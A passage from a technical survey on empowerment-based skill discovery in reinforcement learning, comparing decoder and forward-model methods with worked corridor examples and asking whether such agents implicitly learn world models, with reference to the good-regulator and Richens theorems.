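Potential empowerment is a maximum over all possible skill sets, so an agent has to compare many of them to find it. Levy and colleagues argued in 2024 that this takes far too much interaction with the environment. To score one skill set from one state, the agent has to run many of the set's skills from that state and see where each ends.

The earlier algorithm, Skillset Empowerment, slightly changes one parameter of the skill policy's network at a time and scores each changed policy separately. Suppose the network has 2,000 parameters, and the agent runs 100 skills of five actions each for every changed policy. A single improvement would take a million actions, and the agent would have to return to the same starting state 200,000 times, so the algorithm needs a simulator.

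Variational Intrinsic Control and DIAYN avoid this by scoring new behaviour with the decoder they already have. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) explain in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* that this decoder has been trained to recognise the current skills, so its estimate can be much too low for any others. Suppose code A sends the corridor agent left, code B sends it right, and the decoder gives the correct code 99 per cent probability in each case. If the two codes swapped meanings, the skills would still carry 1 bit, but the old decoder would score them at −5.6 bits. Training normally changes skills more gradually, but the same error can discourage changes that would make them more diverse.

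The 2025 method gives each policy it tests its own decoder, trained on that policy's outcomes. In an empty two-dimensional room, it learned 11.5 bits of skills, or about 3,000 distinct skills. The same algorithm with an ordinary decoder learned 5.9 bits, or about 60 skills. When the agent could push an object and saw only images, the method learned 9.2 bits, compared with 4.0 for the ordinary decoder. These environments were simple, and each skill lasted seven actions. The improvement also depends on a forward model, because the method assumes that the agent has already learned the transition dynamics. Levy and colleagues call this assumption the method's main limitation.

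### A smaller model in place of the simulator

Latent-Predictive Empowerment, the 2024 method, still compares many skill sets but doesn't need a simulator. It uses two networks that each describe an outcome as a short list of numbers, y. The predictor, p, works from the starting state and a sequence of actions. The encoder, e, works from the starting state and the state in which the agent actually ended up. The score of a skill set is

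J = I(Z; Y) − average of D[p(y | s₀, a) ‖ e(y | s₀, sₙ)]

The first term is the information that the predicted description gives about the skill, and a decoder is used to estimate a lower bound on this information. On its own, this term would reward the predictor for giving every action sequence its own description, even if two sequences led to the same place.

The second term, D, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictor's description and the encoder's. It penalises the predictor for describing two sequences differently when they end in the same state, because the encoder receives only the final state and gives both the same description.

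In the corridor, suppose the agent has four equally likely skills: go left, go right, stay and press the dead button. If the predictor gives each skill its own description, the first term is 2 bits. Staying and pressing the button end in the same state, so the encoder does best there by giving each of their two descriptions a probability of ½. This subtracts 1 bit for each of these two skills and nothing for the other two, an average of 0.5 bits. The score is therefore 1.5 bits, which equals the information that the four skills carry about the outcome.

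Levy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the skill set with the highest J also has the highest mutual information between skills and final states. One condition is that some skill set both makes every skill as easy to identify as possible and has perfect agreement between the predictor and encoder. They consider this condition more realistic when the range of skills is small.

The method reduces interaction with the environment because the first term needs only the predictor, which can score thousands of skill sets without the agent moving. For the second term, the agent can mostly reuse stored records of where it started, what it did and where it ended up. Between updates, it only has to run its current skills.

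The predictor has much less to learn than a simulator because it only has to predict enough about the end of a sequence to show which sequences have different results. It doesn't produce images or intermediate states. But it is still a forward model, and the agent can query it about sequences it has never tried.

The researchers tested the method in five environments, four of them highly random. In one, the agent moved around a room, and after every move chance decided which of four identical rooms it was in. In another, the agent moved across a grid of coloured squares that all changed colour at every step. Each of these also had a version with an object that the agent could carry. The fifth environment was the mountain car, a standard deterministic problem about a car in a valley. The table converts some of the results into bits:

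| Method | Four random rooms, with object | Changing colours, with object | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-Predictive Empowerment | 12.4 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Skillset Empowerment, exact simulator | 12.6 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Skillset Empowerment, learned simulator | 2.6 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| Skillset Empowerment, standard compressed model | 3.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 |

Unlike the small predictor, a learned simulator matched an exact simulator only in the deterministic environment, because it couldn't accurately predict the random parts of the other environments. The standard compressed model also did poorly. Its training rewards the predictor and encoder for agreeing, but doesn't directly reward the encoder for describing different outcomes differently.

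These tests covered only short sequences of five or ten actions, which the agent chose in advance. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method a poor measure of longer-term empowerment, especially in random environments. They also measured only how many skills the agent learned from a given state and didn't train it to seek states where it could learn more.

### Does an agent have to make the comparison?

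SEE's later success weakens the case for a simulator. Its agents learned to seek empowered states even though SEE improves one set of skills gradually, with one decoder, and never searches thousands of alternatives from each state.

However, Ji and colleagues trained each agent for at least 100 million steps, so their results don't show that SEE can work with little interaction. In Craftax-Classic, they also used copied game states, which served one of the main purposes of a simulator. Levy and colleagues were right that accurate comparisons require a lot of interaction, but an agent can learn useful behaviour without making many of them.

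The two lines of research also disagree about which skill-learning methods work. SEE builds on contrastive successor features, which the 2025 study tested in its small environments. The method's estimated information there was close to zero or negative, while Variational Intrinsic Control reached 5.9 bits in the empty room. The study measured how precisely skills could target different end points after seven actions, whereas Ji and colleagues looked for large-scale behaviour, such as reaching a ball or making tools. A method can evidently be poor at precise targeting and still provide a good basis for large-scale behaviour.

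Reusing old experience can also reduce the need for new interaction. The occupancy models in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* learn entirely from a fixed set of recordings. In one maze, their empowerment estimates were highest where corridors met. In another, the estimates were very low at the entrances to teleporters, which sent the agent to random exits.

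The researchers also adapted four existing kinds of estimator without occupancy models to the same recordings. One gave nearly the maximum value everywhere, another gave almost unlimited values, and the best captured only the broad pattern. A fixed recording doesn't provide the new experience that corrects such errors when an agent is acting.

The researchers then gave agents a bonus for actions that led to states with high estimated empowerment. The bonus helped them learn to reach goals in five combinations of task and recordings, and did no harm in the others. The saving again came from a forward model, because an occupancy model is a kind of forward model.

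### Places the decoder has never seen

Without a forward model, an agent's reward can discourage it from discovering new options. Suppose the corridor agent has three equally likely skills. A goes left, while B and C both stay. The agent would have more control if C went right instead, but the decoder has never seen it end up there. Assume that it gives all three codes a probability of ⅓ when it does:

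| Skill | Reward if C stays | Reward if C goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A (left) | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| B (stay) | 0.58 bits | 0.58 bits |
| C | 0.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Average | 0.92 bits | 0.72 bits |

The true information would rise from 0.92 to 1.58 bits, but the estimate falls to 0.72. The decoder would soon learn to recognise C if the agent kept going right, but the agent learns to stay because C's reward is lower.

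Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration*, call this problem pessimistic exploration. They point out that a decoder can be unsure for two reasons, both of which make the ordinary reward low. When B and C both stay, the decoder can't tell them apart however much data it has, so the agent has to change its skills. When C goes right, the decoder only lacks data, and the agent should go there more often.

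Their remedy, DISDAIN, trains several decoders from different random starting points and rewards the agent for visiting states where they disagree:

bonus = H(average of the decoders' guesses) − average of H(each decoder's guess)

Suppose there are two decoders, and in an unfamiliar cell one gives skill A a probability of 1 while the other gives skill C a probability of 1. Their average prediction is half A and half C, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so the bonus is 1 bit. In the cell where B and C both stay, the two decoders have learned to give each a probability of ½. The average prediction and the separate predictions then all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the bonus is zero. The bonus fades as the decoders see more data and come to agree. It depends on the decoders making different predictions in unfamiliar cells, because if they all gave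 every skill the same probability, the bonus there would be zero too.

Strouse and colleagues first tested this in a grid of four connected rooms with 104 cells. The agent started in a corner and had 20 steps for each skill, enough to reach all but one cell. Agents without the bonus learned fewer than 30 distinct skills and barely left the first room. Agents with the bonus explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, with around 90 in the best runs. Using two decoders without rewarding their disagreement helped only a little. When the researchers picked a target cell and ran the skill that the decoder thought most likely to end there, agents with more skills also reached more targets.

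In this small grid, a simple bonus for rarely visited cells worked as well, but it is impractical for games with images, where the same screen may almost never appear twice. Across 57 Atari games, DISDAIN increased the number of skills the agents learned, while random network distillation, a widely used novelty bonus, didn't significantly help. The researchers suggest this is because such bonuses were designed for fixed rewards, whereas a decoder's rewards change throughout training.

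*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) identifies a weakness in this remedy, which gives skills a bonus for reaching areas where the decoders disagree. The bonus in a new area shrinks once the first skills reach it, so the rest gain little by following. If all the skills have gathered in an area that is easy to reach, the decoders already agree about it, so the bonus doesn't encourage the skills to explore around it.

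Learned forward models can also make unfamiliar places look unrewarding, and Jung and colleagues similarly dealt with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. But a decoder's knowledge goes out of date more quickly. An action's outcome doesn't depend on which skills the agent has, so a forward model can keep using old observations. A decoder has to learn which skill leads where, which changes whenever the skills do. A place the agent has visited many times can therefore become unfamiliar to the decoder again.

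Latent-Predictive Empowerment encourages exploration without a separate bonus. If the agent has never pressed the button, it has no recorded outcome that would contradict the predictor, so the predictor can give pressing the button its own description. A skill set that includes pressing it then scores higher. When the agent tries the button, it ends up in the same cell as if it had stayed, and it can drop the skill. The method treats an untested action as a new option until experience shows otherwise, whereas an ordinary decoder gives little credit for a new outcome until it has learned to recognise it.

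### A door locked overnight

An agent's estimates can also go wrong when the environment changes. The comparison below is an inference from how the methods store what they learn, not an experimental result.

Suppose the long corridor has a door in the middle, and someone later locks it. The cell beside the door used to have a ten-step empowerment of log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits. The agent can now reach only 11 cells from there, so the true value is 3.46 bits. The lock lowers the empowerment of the ten cells nearest the door on each side, and the drop is smaller for cells further away.

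An agent with an otherwise accurate one-step model can recompute its empowerment once it has corrected the model, as it could when the dead button began to open a hatch. Here it has to correct only two predictions, one for each side of the door, to update its empowerment estimates for all 20 cells.

In SEE and the method of Mohamed and Rezende, a network stores the empowerment values, so the agent has to relearn them from new experience. Because networks generalise, new experience near the door may also change the estimates for other cells, but not necessarily by the right amount.

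An agent with a forward model may still recover slowly, because it has to find out that the door is locked and a model based on simple counts updates slowly. If the agent has gone through the door 100 times, one failure lowers the estimated chance of success only to 99 per cent, and it takes 100 failures to lower it to 50. The agent needs a way to recognise a lasting change and discard old evidence.

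The kind of forward model also matters. A model that predicts the result of a whole action sequence or skill, such as LatentGCE or an occupancy model, has to revise its prediction for every sequence or skill that would have taken the agent through the door.

The estimator in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* would be especially vulnerable to changes in the environment. The researchers froze it after training, then used its estimates as a bonus to guide agents in the same environment. If a wall had since closed off one of the maze's junctions, the bonus would still have directed agents there. The researchers reduced the bonus to zero halfway through the agents' training, which would limit the damage.

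An agent without a forward model will probably find it easier to adjust to a lost option than to a new one. If its estimate for a state is too high, it will keep going there and collect the experience that corrects the mistake. If someone unlocks a door in an area the agent considers worthless, the agent may never go back to find out. An agent with a one-step model could avoid the area for the same reason, but if it saw the door open once, it could work out how this changed the empowerment of every cell nearby.

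An agent without a forward model can still respond at once to a change, but only if it can see the change and its training included changes of that kind. If the agent can see whether the door is locked and has trained with it both locked and unlocked, the lock is part of the state, and the network can give a different value as soon as the agent sees that the door is locked.

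## Does an agent trained without a forward model learn one anyway?

An agent can learn to seek control using a decoder, a policy and a critic, without a network that predicts the next state. Those networks may still learn information about the environment's dynamics during training. The decoder is the most likely to contain it, because Bayes' rule relates the decoder to the forward model it replaced.

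### The forward model inside the decoder

For an agent that acts through skills, Bayes' rule can be written as

q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z) = p(s₊ | s₀, z) / p(s₊ | s₀)

This holds for an optimal decoder, which makes the variational lower bound equal to the true mutual information. The left side is the factor by which seeing the outcome changes the probability of skill z. The right side is the probability of the outcome under skill z divided by its average probability over all the skills. An agent that also knows that average, p(s₊ | s₀), can multiply the ratio by it to get p(s₊ | s₀, z), which is a forward model of the skills.

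Suppose one move in five fails in the corridor, and the agent has three equally likely skills that last one step: go left, go right and stay. The table works out what the first skill does, using only the decoder and a count of where the agent ends up:

| Outcome | Overall frequency | Decoder's probability for "go left" | Divided by ⅓ | Multiplied by the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell to the left | 4/15 | 1 | 3 | 4/5 |
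| Same cell | 7/15 | 1/7 | 3/7 | 1/5 |
| Cell to the right | 4/15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the correct prediction. Going left works four times in five, although nobody trained a network to predict this.

The agent doesn't need the frequencies to choose a skill for reaching a particular cell. The frequency of that outcome is the same whichever skill it considers, so the skill with the highest ratio is the most likely to reach it. A decoder is therefore well suited to finding a way to a given goal.

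It is less suited to prediction, because it can only assess outcomes that someone proposes. Proposing every possible outcome is easy with three cells, but there are far too many possible images to do the same with them.

The decoder also describes whole skills. It may be unable to distinguish two skills that reach the same cell by different routes, and it doesn't give the result of a single action, which Richens and colleagues require of a world model. It also contains no information about actions outside the skill set. If no skill ever presses the button, the optimal decoder is the same whether the button does nothing or opens a hatch.

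The critic may also contain an implicit model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's value estimates can determine the transition probabilities if the estimates cover a rich enough set of rewards.

### A lamp and a door

The random lamp from the first section shows which part of the dynamics a decoder leaves out. Suppose the lamp changes state with some fixed probability at each step. An outcome now consists of a cell and a lamp state, and because the agent can't affect the lamp, the probability splits in two:

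p(cell, lamp | s₀, z) = p(cell | s₀, z) × p(lamp | s₀)

The second factor is the same for every skill, so it cancels in the ratio, and the optimal decoder depends only on the cell.

The lamp adds 1 bit of uncertainty to the next observation if it changes half the time, and 0.47 bits if it changes one time in ten. When moves never fail, the agent's empowerment is 1.58 bits in both cases. Two agents trained in these two corridors could learn identical decoders, so nobody could tell from either decoder how often the lamp changes.

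An agent's empowerment can depend on how likely a door is to open. Suppose the door to the agent's right is shut now, and at each later step it is open or shut at random, independently of earlier steps. In two steps, an agent that reacts to the door can end up two cells to the left, one cell to the left, where it started or, if the door opens in time, one cell to the right. Its two-step empowerment is 1.58 bits if the door never opens, 1.70 bits if it is open half the time, and 2 bits if it is certain to open.

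The optimal decoder also depends on how often the door opens. Suppose the agent has one skill for each of the four destinations, all equally likely, and is still in its old cell after two steps. The decoder should give "go right" a probability of ½ if the door never opens, ⅓ if it is open half the time, and zero if it always opens. To train this decoder correctly, the agent must therefore learn how often the door opens.

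### Forward and backward representations

Bastankhah and colleagues turned this intuition into a general theory. They divide the decoder into two representations, one of the starting state and one of the outcome:

q(z | s₀, s₊) = q(z | φ(s₀), ψ(s₊))

φ is the forward representation and ψ is the backward representation. Both are assumed to be minimal, meaning two states share a representation exactly when swapping one for the other never changes the decoder's output.

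The forward representation groups states that offer the same possible futures, even if the agent needs different actions to reach them. For example, in one version of a game, button A makes a character jump and button B makes it crouch, while in another the buttons are swapped. A proof shows that an agent that maximises empowerment uses the corresponding button in each version, so "jump" remains the same skill, and that the forward representation is identical in both.

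One experiment used a maze with two rooms. In one room, each action moved the agent twice as far, but the agent could choose from only half the usual range of actions, so the possible movements were the same in both rooms. During training, the representations of matching positions in the two rooms quickly became more similar. This suggests that the decoder stores which effects the agent can bring about, and the policy stores which actions produce them.

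The backward representation groups states that the same skills reach in the same proportions. Being in a particular cell with the lamp on has the same backward representation as being there with the lamp off, because both give the same evidence about which skill the agent used. The backward representation can also group states that leave the agent with very different options. If a door is unlocked half the time, whatever the agent does, then arriving beside it has the same backward representation whether it is locked or unlocked. The forward representations differ because the agent has more options when the door is unlocked.

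Bastankhah and colleagues tested what happens if the two representations have to agree, using a small environment that they could solve exactly. Two states, b and c, offered identical futures and so had the same forward representation. When the researchers forced the decoder to treat b and c as the same outcome too, the empowerment of a third state, A, fell from 0.69 nats (1 bit) to 0. One bit is the value of a free choice between two outcomes, and under the constraint the two outcomes counted as one.

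This matters because most skill-learning methods, including SEE, use one network for both roles. But the loss is an extreme case. A shared network can avoid it by representing b and c differently, although it then stores a distinction that doesn't affect what the agent can do next.

### Why the agent can ignore the lamp

Let y be the agent's position, w the door and e the lamp, which stand for the controllable, control-relevant and irrelevant parts of the state. The theory assumes that their dynamics separate:

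p(s' | s, a) = p(y' | y, w, a) × p(w' | w) × p(e' | e)

The earlier theorem, that some optimal set of skills ignores the lamp, depends on this assumption. The lamp's future is the same whatever skill the agent uses, so the lamp alone carries no information about the skill. Most of the proof shows that the agent also gains nothing by basing its movements on what the lamp does.

The proof replaces each skill that depends on the lamp with one that depends on an imaginary lamp. The new skill draws its actions as if the lamp were going to end in the state for which the original skills were easiest to tell apart. The real lamp doesn't affect where each action takes the agent, so the new skill visits each cell with the same probability as the old one did when the lamp ended in that state. The new skills are therefore at least as easy to tell apart as the old ones were on average. They may depend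 on the time step, but an earlier theorem guarantees that there are equivalent skills that don't.

Some optimal skills do depend on the lamp, though. Suppose one skill goes left when the lamp is on and right when it is off, and a second skill does the opposite. Over one step, this pair carries 1 bit, the same as always going left and always going right. But a decoder can identify the skill only if its input includes whether the lamp was on when the agent set off.

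Bastankhah and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, policy minimality, which means that among policies that lead to the same outcomes, the agent uses the one whose actions share the least information with the state. They conclude that both representations ignore the lamp if this assumption holds, the representations are minimal, and the lamp can get from any of its states to any other.

Policy minimality, as defined, seems too weak to make an agent ignore irrelevant features. It compares only policies that lead to the same outcomes from every starting state. A skill that goes left or right depending on the state of an irrelevant lamp doesn't lead to the same outcomes as one that always goes left, so the definition wouldn't replace the first with the second. The proof nevertheless relies on this assumption to select skills that ignore the lamp. It is safer to conclude that an agent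 loses no empowerment by ignoring irrelevant features, but that any preference for ignoring them must come from something else, such as the way neural networks learn.

### Skills as extreme points

The skills an agent learns determine what its decoder can contain. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) explains geometrically which skills are learned. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of finding the agent in each state. The achievable points form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.

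In the corridor without failures, with a one-step horizon, the polytope is a triangle with corners "left", "right" and "stay". A skill that goes left or right with equal probability is the midpoint of the side between those two corners.

The information that a set of skills carries is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between each skill's distribution of outcomes and the set's average distribution. With the three corners as skills, each has a divergence of 1.58 bits. The coin-tossing skill has a divergence of only 0.58 bits, so giving it any probability would lower the information. In general, an agent that maximises information uses only corners, and all the skills it uses have the same divergence from the average distribution.

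Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, apart from special symmetrical cases, the agent learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states. There can be many more corners than that, up to the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so the agent doesn't use them all. With ten states and four actions, there can be about a million corners, but the agent learns at most ten skills. Allowing more codes would only produce duplicate skills.

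Each corner is the best policy for some reward, so the agent will lack the best policy for many rewards. Its decoder will also lack information that only those policies would have revealed.

Bastankhah and colleagues use this to construct a case in which an agent loses information that is relevant to control. Imagine two versions of a room, H and K, which the agent is equally likely to enter whatever it does. Each has three levers:

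| Lever | From H | From K |
|---|---|---|
| First | Always leads to J | Always leads to J |
| Second | Always leads to L | Always leads to L |
| Third | J 20% of the time, L 80% | J 50% of the time, L 50% |

An agent that maximises empowerment pulls the first and second levers half the time each. It never pulls the third, because that lever's results are a mixture of the other two levers' results. The agent's experience is therefore the same in rooms H and K, and both its representations merge the two rooms, although the rooms' dynamics differ.

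This loss of information is harmless while the first two levers work, because they are the most reliable way to reach either destination. If someone removed the first lever, an agent that wanted to reach J would have to rely on the third, and it would matter whether that lever had a 20 or a 50 per cent chance of getting it there. An agent with an accurate one-step model would already have that probability.

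### When the agent keeps everything relevant

Bastankhah and colleagues also give conditions that rule out this loss. The relevant part of the environment has to be deterministic, and for any two of its states there has to be a starting point from which the agent can reach either one in exactly n steps. If the agent then maximises n-step empowerment, the backward representation alone distinguishes every pair of relevant states.

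An optimal set of skills must reach every outcome that the agent could reach, because adding a skill for a missing outcome would always increase the information between skills and outcomes. When nothing is random, each skill leads to only one outcome, so observing one of two outcomes rules out every skill that leads to the other. The decoder therefore has to tell the two outcomes apart.

A corridor of 21 cells meets the conditions for ten steps, because an agent in the middle can reach either end. In a longer corridor, no starting cell is within ten steps of both ends, so the guarantee does not apply. The researchers checked the result in 50 random deterministic environments with five states each. The decoder's outputs for any two states were always at least 2 apart, which is the distance between two probability distributions that do not overlap.

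In such an environment, the decoder is close to a model the agent can query. To find out what a skill does, the agent could go through the possible outcomes and check which ones the decoder matches to that skill. If there is a lamp, this search would return the right cell, but with the lamp in either state.

In a related result, Levy and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent's average empowerment is as high as it can be when its encoding of observations keeps everything needed to predict the next observation. Suppose the way to the right is open half the time, again at random. An agent that registers whether it is open has an average one-step empowerment of 1.29 bits, compared with 1.17 bits for an agent whose encoding doesn't distinguish open from closed.

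This is consistent with ignoring the lamp, even though the lamp also helps predict the next observation. The theorem sets only an upper limit, and an encoding that drops the lamp and keeps the door reaches the same limit.

In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) prove that the features learned by contrastive successor features, the method SEE builds on, match the true state up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation or a change of scale. Their strict assumptions require every step to change the state by the same distance, which excludes standing still, and the changes to be spread evenly over all directions and centred on the direction of the current skill. A lamp that the agent can't influence would break this pattern, so the result applies only where the agent controls every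 part of the state.

In practice the features were still informative. In simulations of a two-legged runner and two four-legged robots, a linear formula could recover the true state from the features with high accuracy. The formula was less accurate when the agent had only a small fixed set of skills, and such agents also explored less of the environment. It was also less accurate when the features had fewer dimensions than the true state, but agents with these features still did well on new tasks.

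These results concern only which states an agent's representations distinguish, and Richens and colleagues require more than that of a world model.

### Tests with added noise

Bastankhah and colleagues trained agents in three simulations and added irrelevant random numbers to the agents' observations. The numbers were correlated over time, so they were partly predictable.

| Environment | Original observation | Added noise |
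|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 2 numbers | 5 numbers |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 29 numbers | 10 numbers |
| Kitchen with a robot arm | Colour image, 64 × 64 pixels | Random colour patch, 10 × 10 pixels |

The researchers changed one input at a time and measured how much the learned representation varied. In all three environments, it was at least about a thousand times more sensitive to the real state than to the noise.

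They then froze the representations and trained new agents to earn an ordinary reward. These agents did substantially better than agents that worked from the raw, noisy observations. The representations therefore retain useful information, but we can't tell whether they are better than those a forward model would provide, because no agent in the comparison used a forward model.

In the maze, a linear formula recovered both of the agent's coordinates from the representation almost perfectly. The representation also remained insensitive to noise patterns that hadn't appeared in training.

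The theory requires minimal representations and policies. The experiments did nothing to enforce either, yet the representations ignored the noise. One possible explanation was that the networks were too small to store it, so the researchers enlarged the decoder to eight layers, the policy to five, and the skill code from 2 numbers to 16. The representations still ignored the noise.

Two further tests suggest why. The first used the action-inferring method from *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. When the policy that collected the data was almost independent of the noise, the learned representation encoded little of it. As the policy reacted more to the noise, the representation encoded more of it. This follows from Bayes' rule, because if actions depend on the noise, the noise is evidence of which action was taken. A decoder alone therefore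 doesn't guarantee that the representation will leave out irrelevant information, and the agent's behaviour must also not depend on that information.

The second test used bisimulation, which gives two states similar representations if they lead to similar rewards and similar futures. The version tested learns a forward model to compare those futures. Its representation left out noise that was different at every step but included noise that was correlated over time, because the forward model could predict it. The representation also became much less sensitive to one of the maze's coordinates when the reward depended only on the other. Both results fit the theory, since a forward model captures whatever is predictable and training on a reward favours whatever is relevant to that reward.

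However, these experiments don't test pure empowerment, because the agents learned with METRA, a leading skill-learning algorithm. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) found that METRA trains its representation on an objective that approximates a contrastive lower bound on mutual information, but trains its policy on that bound plus an extra term that encourages exploration. When they removed the extra term from their own simplified version of METRA, the agent failed to discover skills.

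The representations in the experiments are therefore close to those in the theory, but the policies do not strictly maximise empowerment. METRA also uses a single representation for both roles and compares consecutive states, rather than a starting state with a much later one. The experiments show that noise-free representations emerge in a practical method related to the one in the theorem.

### How much of a model is it?

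Bastankhah and colleagues call what the agent learns "an implicit, control-centric model of the world". "Implicit" is accurate because nobody trained the decoder as a forward model, but an optimal decoder still contains the relative probabilities of every outcome under each skill.

"Control-centric" is also a fair description, but the model can be incomplete even within the part of the world the agent can control, as it is in the room with three levers. The researchers say it is unclear whether the representations are enough to recover the full causal structure of the features that matter for control.

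A model centred on control can also leave out things that matter for other reasons. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, compared representations that help predict the next state with representations that help infer the action. They proved that the first kind retains enough information to learn the best policy, whatever the reward. The second kind can fail, even with unlimited data and perfect training, because the reward may depend on something the agent doesn't control.

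One example in the literature is a self-driving car, which needs to detect the colour of a traffic light. A red light doesn't physically stop a car, so on an empty road, an agent whose objective covered only what it could bring about would have no incentive to detect the light. It would later have trouble learning to obey it.

The experiments also didn't test the model's predictions. They measured which features the representations contain and whether these help with later tasks, but they didn't use the decoder to predict where an untried sequence of skills would lead, or compare its implied probabilities with the true ones. In a small environment, one could do this by combining the decoder with a count of outcomes, as the formula at the start of this section shows.

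Finally, the theory assumes that the agent observes the whole state. Suppose the lock on the corridor door is invisible and stays locked or unlocked for hours at a time. An agent that has just tried the door should remember the result, because it determines which cells the agent can reach. The theorems don't establish whether an agent would learn to remember it by maximising empowerment. The 2025 result of Levy and colleagues allows for hidden states, but only if the current observation contains everything that past observations could reveal about the next one, so it doesn't cover the invisible lock either.

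## Do proofs that capable agents contain world models cover empowerment?

Several recent proofs show that an agent must contain a model of its environment if it can succeed at a wide enough range of goals, whatever its design and training. They don't cover agents that maximise empowerment, because they assume success at particular goals, which empowerment doesn't require. If they did, it would matter less that a decoder can leave things out, because the agent's policy would have to contain an accurate model anyway.

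The idea that control requires a model goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Under strong assumptions, it shows that an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment has a deterministic policy, which Conant and Ashby count as the model. That policy could choose the same action in every state. For example, an agent whose task is to remain in one cell of the corridor can do so perfectly by always choosing to stay, without any information about where the other actions lead.

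In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add that the theorem covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. They prove a version that covers every good regulator, but their "model" is a set of beliefs that an outside observer can attribute to the agent, and these beliefs may be trivial. Regulation is also a poor match for empowerment, because a regulator narrows the range of outcomes, whereas an empowered agent can choose from a wide range.

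### Goals built from smaller goals

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the full state and receives a goal as an extra input. Its policy is deterministic, so the same goal and history always produce the same action.

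The simplest goals are to be in a particular state or take a particular action now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal combines several of these in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of parts. A composite goal is met by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot could either repair a faulty machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to choose the option more likely to work.

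The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every composite goal up to some maximum depth n, it has to satisfy a regret bound:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed 90 per cent of the time, this agent has to succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof is a procedure for extracting transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a move to the right succeeds from a certain cell in the corridor. The observer gives the agent a composite goal with two options:

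- Begin by going right. Then try the move from that cell ten times, succeeding **at most k times**.
- Begin by staying. Then try the move from that cell ten times, succeeding **more than k times**.

The agent can't influence whether an attempt succeeds. It can only choose the more likely option, and its first action reveals which one it chose. If the move succeeds four times in five, the probabilities are:

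| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | Stay |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | Stay |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Go right |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | Go right |

The observer raises k until the agent switches. An optimal agent switches at k = 8, so the estimate is (8 − ½) / 10, or 0.75, while the true value is 0.8. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at k = 80 and the estimate is 0.795.

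An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, it can choose either option when k is 8, because the worse one is still more than half as likely as the better one. When k is 9 it has to go right, so the estimate is either 0.75 or 0.85.

Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome gives a model of the whole environment. Theorem 1 limits the error of each estimate:

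|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because the first action counts as one part and each attempt as two. For an optimal agent and a success rate of 0.8, the error bound is 0.13 with ten attempts and 0.04 with 100. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it satisfies the regret bound for deep enough goals. The model can still miss rare events, because a small absolute error can be large compared with a tiny probability.

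The proof requires the agent to be good at only some composite goals. For each transition, the observer needs as many goals as there are attempts.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Theorem 2 shows that a better proof couldn't supply one, because even a policy that is optimal for every goal concerning only the next state puts no limits on any transition probability.

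The proof uses environments in which every action has the same effect, like the cell with the machine that throws the agent to a random place. All the agent's actions are equally good for reaching any next state it is asked to reach, so its choices can be the same whether the machine sends it there 10 per cent or 90 per cent of the time. More generally, we can infer from the agent's choices that one action is at least as good as the others, but not how likely it is to work.

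### Recovering a model from an agent that had one

Richens and colleagues tested their approach in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps.

They used a simpler kind of query, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. In the corridor, seven successful moves in a row have a probability of 0.21 and a single failure has a probability of 0.20, so an optimal agent asked to achieve one or the other should aim for the successes. If the run is eight moves long, its probability falls to 0.17, so the agent should aim for the failure. These two choices alone show that the success rate is between 0.797 and 0.812.

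Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals. For each agent, the researchers found the greatest depth at which it fell short of the best possible success rate by an average of 4 per cent. The average error in the recovered model was roughly proportional to one over the square root of that depth. The researchers could recover the model even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

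However, these agents already had a world model. According to the paper's appendix, each one learned a model from its random experience and planned with it. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that one can recover a model from behaviour. But it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would develop one.

The detailed results are consistent with the procedure recovering whatever model the agent had. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, then stopped improving. For agents with only 500 steps, deeper queries reduced it only from 0.171 to 0.155. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own models. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, the procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they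 are true.

### Who can query the model?

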